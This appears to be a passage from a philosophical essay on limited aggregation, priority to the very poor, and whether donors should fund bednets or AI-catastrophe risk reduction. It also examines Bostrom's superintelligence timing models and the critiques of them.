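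He also cites a public dispute in Oregon. In 1990, officials ranking treatments for the state's Medicaid programme put capping teeth ahead of treating fatal appendicitis. The ranking caused outrage, as we would expect if most people think minor complaints can't add up to outweigh a death. Daniel Hausman attributes the outrage to compassion for the dying, but Voorhoeve answers that his own rule is also based on compassion.

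The survey covered harms that were certain to occur, and Voorhoeve limits his discussion to such cases for simplicity, so none of this evidence is about small chances of death. Using his rule to compare Aid with Protection requires deciding whether a tiny risk of a terrible harm is more like paraplegia or more like a headache.

### Tiny chances of death

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that a claim to avoid a tiny risk of death is like a claim to avoid a headache, in that neither is relevant when someone else faces almost certain death. In one case, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or for research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe in a country of 100 million people. The research averts 50 expected deaths and the treatment averts ten. Curran turns Voorhoeve's idea into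 a test on which a claim is relevant only if its holder could permissibly refuse to bear the harm to spare the other person theirs. Suppose Harry sees a child choking across a road, and crossing carries a very small risk that a car will kill him. He is morally required to cross, so his claim to avoid that risk isn't relevant to the child's.

The same test favours Aid in the running example. A one-in-a-million risk of death is about the risk of ten car trips. It would be wrong to refuse so small a risk if taking it would spare a stranger a 1% chance of death. But we could surely refuse a 0.7% risk for the same purpose, so claims to Protection would count if it cut each person's risk by that much. For a cut of one in 10,000, or the risk of about 1,000 car trips, it is unclear whether the claims would count. This matters because Protection would then avert 800,000 expected deaths, and the donor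 would have to count all of them or none.

Judging ex post might seem to help Protection, because it focuses on the people who will actually die. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) discusses a case in which five doses of a medicine can either cure Bernard, who will almost certainly die without them, or vaccinate five people, exactly one of whom will otherwise get the disease. Bernard's claim is five times as strong as anyone else's ex ante, but the claims are equal ex post, because one person will die whichever option we choose.

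This doesn't help when everyone shares the same risk. If each of the 100 million people faced a separate risk, Arthur could tell the ten patients that he expected to save about 50 others. With a shared risk, he will almost certainly save nobody by letting the patients die. Curran therefore discounts each of the 100 million claims to almost nothing, and concludes that, on both readings, Arthur should pay for the treatment. Deciding which claims are relevant before discounting them for improbability would avoid this conclusion, but it would also forbid planes from flying over an island with one inhabitant, since the remote chance of killing that person would exclude every passenger's claim to a shorter journey.

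Priority might strengthen claims against a catastrophe if the danger is already high, because people in danger have worse prospects. Curran mentions this possibility without settling it. In the running example, the effect is small. With square-root weights applied to prospects, a 10% risk of catastrophe strengthens a very poor person's claim by about 3%. It also strengthens the claims of the people Aid would reach by the same amount, because they face that risk too.

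Curran doesn't treat the argument as a decisive reason to ignore catastrophes. A plausible theory should at least permit us to guard against them, and should forbid us to let a man die so that a trainload of passengers can arrive on time. Curran suspects no theory can consistently do both.

### Trouble for the relevance view

Some critics reject the relevance view because it lets an option we won't choose affect what we should do. Suppose Protection cuts everyone's risk by one in 10,000, and claims count unless they are more than 100 times weaker than the strongest one. Protection then easily beats Aid. But if a third project of the same cost would save one person from certain death, the claims to Protection become too weak to count, while the claims to Aid still count. On the relevance view, the donor should now choose Aid, although neither Aid nor Protection would help that person.

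Voorhoeve replies that promises work similarly. Suppose you would rather live alone than offer your spare room to an asylum seeker, and you aren't obliged to offer it. If a friend you've promised the room to then asks to stay, you can no longer keep it empty, but you may give it to the asylum seeker. The friend's request rules out an option even if the friend doesn't get the room.

Tomlin (2017), in *On limited aggregation*, presents a harder problem. Supporters of the relevance view usually discuss groups in which everybody has the same claim, but real groups are mixed, so we have to decide which claim sets the standard for relevance. If we use the strongest claim on either side, the fact that an option helps an extra person can count against it. For example, a lifeboat crew rightly chooses to save 100 people from a mild impairment rather than ten people from a severe one. On the way, the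 crew learns that a dying person is with the 100. Mild impairments don't count when a life is at stake, but severe ones do, and ten of them outweigh one death, so the crew has to turn around and help the ten.

The same thing can happen to Protection. Suppose the version that cuts the risk by one in 10,000 would also save one very poor person from certain death. That person's claim is so strong that the other claims to Protection no longer count. Only one life then counts in favor of Protection, against the 1,000 expected deaths that Aid would prevent, so this improvement to Protection means the donor should switch to Aid.

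We could instead compare each claim only with the strongest one on the other side. In Tomlin's example, ten people facing severe impairment narrowly outweigh one who is dying. We then add one person with a mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion such people to the other. The person added to the dying person's side counts, because the strongest claim against theirs is a severe impairment, while the billion don't count because they compete with a death. Adding all these people can therefore change the decision in favour of the dying person. Tomlin considers more complicated standards and fears that none can avoid both kinds of result.

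Joe Horton's dilemma also concerns mixed groups. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, explains it with hospital wards. In one ward, saving a limb for each of five people outweighs saving one person's life. In another, saving a finger for each of 1,000 people outweighs saving 100 people from paraplegia. If the wards merge, we can help either the dying person and the 100, or the five and the 1,000. Fingers don't count against a life, so we should help the first group, even though we would help neither part of it if the wards were separate. Hart argues that every version of the relevance view has this implication and that it isn't fatal, because claims can affect one another, just as a football team that is worse in every position can still win because its players combine well.

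Horton (2020) raises a separate challenge in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, arguing that these views go wrong when we make several decisions under risk. Wu (2021) replies in *Aggregation and Reductio* that the same conflict arises without risk, and that the mistake lies in Horton's assumptions about how choices at different times should fit together.

Large donors make a series of decisions, so this dispute has practical consequences. The table compares one $4 million grant, roughly the cost of either project, with 7,000 such grants, on the unrealistic assumption that each dollar does as much good as the one before.

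| | One grant ($4 million) | 7,000 grants ($28 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| People Aid reaches | 100,000 | 700 million |
| Cut in each recipient's risk from Aid | 1 point | 1 point |
| Cut in everyone's risk from Protection | 0.0001 points | 0.7 points |
| Expected deaths Aid averts | 1,000 | 7 million |
| Expected deaths Protection averts | 8,000 | 56 million |

Spending more on bednets helps more people but doesn't help each of them more, whereas spending more on AI safety makes everyone safer. A donor who considers one grant at a time will always choose Aid, because the claims to Protection are far too weak to count. A donor who makes a single decision about the whole $28 billion (a quarter of what Anthropic's co-founders have pledged) should choose Protection on the relevance view, because the claims are then close in strength. It seems wrong for the answer to depend on whether the money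 is given in one decision or 7,000.

Strict pairwise comparison has a similar problem with research into charities. Suppose a donor is certain to help Ann. Investigating two other candidates would make all three equally likely to get the help, lowering Ann's chance by 67 percentage points and raising each of the others' by only 33. Under strict pairwise comparison, the donor therefore shouldn't investigate. But the donor could consider one candidate now and the other later, because at each step the newcomer gains at least as much as anyone loses.

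Readers of the argument for bednets raised the same worry about climate change. Each person who works on it reduces the danger to any individual by very little, so if everybody compared claims this way, they might all give to bednets instead. Fischer answered that we may not owe it to anyone to address climate change before more pressing needs. On AI, he agreed that the size of the budget and the achievable cut in risk are the right things to argue about. He still expects bednets to win, because he is pessimistic about our ability to reduce AI risk and thinks that if some work on AI might backfire, even slight risk aversion favours bednets.

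## Could the poor have more to gain from taking the AI risk?

In the running example, Protection makes everyone safer, and the world gives up only the Aid that the same money could have bought. Research on keeping AI systems under control may work roughly like that. But some people want to reduce the risk by slowing or halting AI development, which would also delay whatever good AI would do. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every kind of thinking. The ban would last until the public strongly supported building it and scientists broadly agreed that developers could do so safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to halt development, and lists the loss of beneficial AI capabilities among the drawbacks.

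An AI catastrophe would kill rich and poor alike, but the poor might lose more if superintelligence is delayed. Someone with a short, hard life ahead could have good reason to accept a risk that a comfortable person should refuse. Bostrom makes a similar argument in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, which considers only people who already exist.

### The risky operation

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. In his simplest model, we launch it now or never. Without it, people have 40 more years on average. With it, everyone's risk of dying stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If a launch has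 a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. The threshold is high because the assumed gain is enormous. If success added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. On the forum LessWrong, Bostrom explained that he picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. He added that the model doesn't show a 97% risk to be acceptable.

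His later models include the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose a launch today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. In the basic version, the best wait is about eight months, or about nine years if the risk starts at 50%. In his more elaborate models, the best course is often to move quickly until the technology exists and then pause briefly before full deployment, because researchers could learn most from studying the actual system. He also warns that a badly run pause could backfire, for instance by pushing the work into military programmes.

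The basic timing model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, or 200 million deaths. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of people alive. With a starting risk of 20%, the first year of waiting removes 2 percentage points of risk. That roughly equals the loss from delay in the model, but far exceeds the loss at the actual death rate. Correcting this would lengthen the best wait from eight months to several years.

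### Less to lose and less time to wait

Bostrom thinks people who are old, sick or poor should generally want AI to be launched earlier than secure and comfortable people should, because they have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick can't wait as long for it to become safer. Giving these groups' interests extra weight therefore makes the best launch date for the world as a whole earlier.

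Bostrom argues that poor countries' younger populations narrow the gap in remaining life expectancy with rich countries but don't close it. People with fewer years left have less reason to wait for safer AI, though his formula implies only a modest difference in timing. With a starting risk of 50% and the same rate of safety progress, the best wait is about 7 years for someone with 30 years left and about 10 for someone with 45.

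Even that difference may be an overestimate. The harm a short delay does to a group depends on how many of its members die during it, and someone expected to live another 30 years may still be very unlikely to die in the next five. Many poor people are children, and most of those who survive their first few years will outlive a short delay.

Bostrom also asks whether the length of a person's life should affect how badly off we judge them to be, and he considers four possibilities. This question is part of the wider dispute over lifetime measures.

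| Who counts as worse off | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|
| People with fewer years remaining | Earlier, because the old get more weight |
| People who have lived fewer years so far | Pulls it later, because the young get more weight |
| People whose total lifespan will be shorter | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| People who haven't yet had about 70 years (the "full cup" view) | Significantly later |

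He rejects the second measure with a case about two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because they have lived less so far.

Counting total lifespan treats the two as equally badly off, and Bostrom finds this more plausible. He suggests that in rich countries, people now aged about 80 may have the shortest expected total lifespans, since centenarians have already lived longer and the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. In poor countries, many babies die, so newborns also count as badly off. He leaves open the overall effect in poor countries, which is a serious gap if we want to know what giving priority to the very poor implies.

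On the full cup view, years beyond about 70 add little to a person's life. If so, much of the promised gain from superintelligence disappears, and young people could lose a normal lifespan. Bostrom thinks the view seems attractive mainly because people associate old age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

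### Break-even risks for rich and poor

An example with two people shows how much depends on who benefits. A poor person expects 30 more years at a quality of 0.5, where 1 is a very good year, and a better-off person expects 45 more at a quality of 1. Multiplying years by quality gives 15 for the poor person and 45 for the better-off one. Each person's break-even risk is

1 − (years × quality without AI) ÷ (years × quality if AI succeeds)

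| What success brings | Poor person | Better-off person |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years at quality 1 for both | 1 − 15/60 = 75% | 1 − 45/60 = 25% |
| The same for the better-off person, but the poor person's quality stays at 0.5 | 1 − 15/30 = 50% | 25% |
| The same for the better-off person, but nothing for the poor person | 1 − 15/15 = 0% | 25% |

In the first case, launching at a 50% risk gives the poor person an expected gain of 15 quality-adjusted years and the better-off person an expected loss of 15. Someone who gave extra weight to the poor person's interests would launch. In the last case, the poor person shares the risk of death but gains nothing, so giving their interests extra weight is a reason not to launch, however small the risk.

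The poor person also has a high break-even risk on the full cup view. Suppose this person is 30 and would otherwise die at 60. Success could provide 40 good years before the cup was full at 70, so the break-even risk is still 62.5%. A better-off 35-year-old who would reach 80 anyway has nothing to gain before 70 and should accept no risk. Bostrom expects the full cup view to favour longer delays because it gives more weight to the young, but he has in mind young people who can expect to reach 70, and many people in extreme poverty can't.

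In the running example, the very poor are a tenth of the population. The next table shows the highest catastrophe risk at which a launch is worthwhile for that population as a whole, depending on the weight given to each quality-adjusted year of a very poor person's life.

| What success brings the very poor | Equal weight | 5 times the weight | 10 times the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years at quality 1 | 30% | 43% | 51% |
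| 60 years at quality 0.5 | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Nothing | 24% | 22% | 20% |

Giving extra weight to the very poor makes a risky launch easier to justify in the first two rows and harder in the last. The effect reverses when success would add 5 quality-adjusted years to a very poor person's life. Below that, priority to the worse off favours more caution.

### Priority can also mean caution

These fixed weights determine whose interests count for more, and Bostrom uses priority the same way. But ex post priority also gives extra weight to the worst outcomes in each person's life. Since a catastrophe would cut billions of lives short, that extra weight makes the gamble look worse.

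To compare the two effects, suppose the poor person, aged 30, has had 15 units of well-being so far, and the better-off person, aged 35, has had 35. If they died now, those would be their lifetime totals. Without superintelligence, the poor person's total would reach 30 and the better-off person's 80. With it, the totals would be 75 and 95. The very poor are again a tenth of the population, but this time the benefits reach everyone.

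| Weights | Highest acceptable risk, judged by prospects | Highest acceptable risk, judged by outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| No priority | 30% | 30% |
| Square root | 32% | 27% |
| Logarithmic | 34% | 23% |

Priority makes us accept slightly more risk if we judge by prospects (ex ante), as Bostrom says, but less if we judge by outcomes (ex post), even though success would help the very poor most. His conclusion that priority brings the best date forward therefore depends on a choice between these views that his paper doesn't discuss.

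### Would the benefits reach the poor?

Bostrom notes that citizens of a country that leads in AI might benefit more than others, but does not examine that question in the paper. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed and mostly concerns who uses current AI systems. According to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, and nearly 70% of them live in developing countries. But in some high-income economies two in three people use AI tools, while in many low-income countries the share is close to 5%. The two findings are compatible because most people in the developing world live in middle-income countries.

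UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warned that unmanaged AI could widen the gaps between countries in economic performance, people's capabilities and systems of government. Inequality in human development between rich and poor countries had already grown for four years in a row, according to UN Geneva (2025).

Many people in poorer countries are hopeful about AI. In a global survey described in UNDP's *Human Development progress slows to a 35-year low* (2025), 70% of respondents in countries with low or medium human development expected AI to make them more productive, and two-thirds expected to use it for education, health or work within a year. But Down To Earth's *AI’s role in global job futures unclear as Human Development Index stalls* notes that the report behind the survey reached no conclusion on whether AI would mainly replace workers or help them.

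Poor people may benefit from AI first through schooling. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that people everywhere, including in low-income countries, use generative AI to learn. Whether this helps poor countries catch up may depend on how well the systems work in local languages. Language is a large obstacle because most of the world's more than 7,000 language communities lack access to language AI, according to *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026).

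None of these figures measures whether AI has made poor people healthier or richer. They are also a weak guide to what superintelligence would do, because people can benefit from a vaccine without using the software that helped design it. Bednets may be a better guide. They cost a few dollars each, yet people still die of malaria because they don't have one. If something so cheap doesn't reach everyone who needs it, a treatment for ageing might not either.

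Superintelligence could make treatments and their delivery so cheap that rich people who were only slightly generous would pay for everyone's. One reader raised a similar possibility on the forum where Bostrom posted his paper. Another feared that the powerful would make AI serve only themselves and keep large numbers of people in permanent servitude. If that happened, success would be worse for the poor than having no superintelligence, and no risk would be worth taking for their sake.

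### Averages, consent and other people's lives

Life expectancy is an average, so it can hide very unequal results. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005. Under the simplest model, launching would still be worthwhile at any risk below about one in 80,000, even though nearly everyone would face that risk without gaining anything.

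Another critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live 1,400 years raises the average from 40 years to 42. The critic thought most people would find this horrible.

Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. He also said that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. This is a fair defence of the model as arithmetic. But if unequal outcomes matter, a launch that saves the rich and leaves the poor to die at the usual age is also worse than it looks on average.

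In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks it would be reasonable to require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. When a similar complaint came up on the forum, Bostrom replied that a surgeon's patient presumably makes the final decision, but that analysing the trade-offs first is still useful. That is true, but it doesn't settle who should decide when the choice affects all of humanity.

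A majority vote might not protect the very poor, who are only about a tenth of humanity. In the example, if success would bring them nothing and the risk is 10%, everyone else has reason to vote for the launch and could outvote them. If success would bring them 60 good years and the risk is 50%, the better-off majority could block a launch that the very poor have reason to want.

Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. On the forum, Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom responded that concern for one's children favours waiting, but concern for elderly parents favours speed. He said an analysis of people's wish for humanity to survive would have to come later. He considers the interests of existing people only one part of a more complex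 view, and studies them separately. Häggström calls this caveat a "deniability clause", since it would let Bostrom disown the reckless policies his calculations seem to support.

Concern for humanity's survival can change the result a lot. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) observes that people who aren't purely selfish can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but this doesn't protect against extinction. One forum reader reran Bostrom's basic timing model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% starting risk, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to about 1,008. Very poor parents presumably want their children to survive too, so a short life expectancy alone doesn't show that they would take the gamble.

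### Gains without the gamble

Better-off people already have some of what the poor could gain from superintelligence. In the example, the poor person has 15 quality-adjusted years left and would have 60 if AI succeeded. Raising the 15 years to the better-off person's 45 would provide two-thirds of that gain without any risk of extinction. The poor person's break-even risk would then fall from 75% to 25%.

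No aid programme does this much for each person it reaches. A successful one might more realistically raise the poor person's prospects from 30 years at quality 0.5 to 35 years at 0.55, or from 15 to about 19 quality-adjusted years. That gain is less than a tenth of what AI might add, and the break-even risk would still be 68%. If AI's success really meant 1,400 good years, even a rich person's current life expectancy would be a small fraction of that, so aid can replace AI's benefits to the poor only if those benefits are fairly modest.

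Aid does make waiting less harmful to the poor, though. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would make a later launch better for existing people, because more of them would live to see a safer one. The same should be true of bednets and vaccines. By his formula, with a 50% starting risk, extending a poor person's remaining life expectancy from 30 years to 40 lengthens the best wait from about 7 years to about 9.

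A donor can also fund safety research that doesn't slow AI down. If superintelligence is coming anyway and success would give everyone, rich or poor, 60 good years, then cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth 0.6 quality-adjusted years to each person. Without AI's benefits, the same cut would be worth 0.15 years to the poor person and 0.45 to the better-off one. The hope of large benefits for the poor is therefore a reason to avoid long delays and to favour Protection, as long as the money funds safety rather than a pause. It also strengthens the case for Aid, because someone saved by a bednet today might live long enough to share in those benefits.
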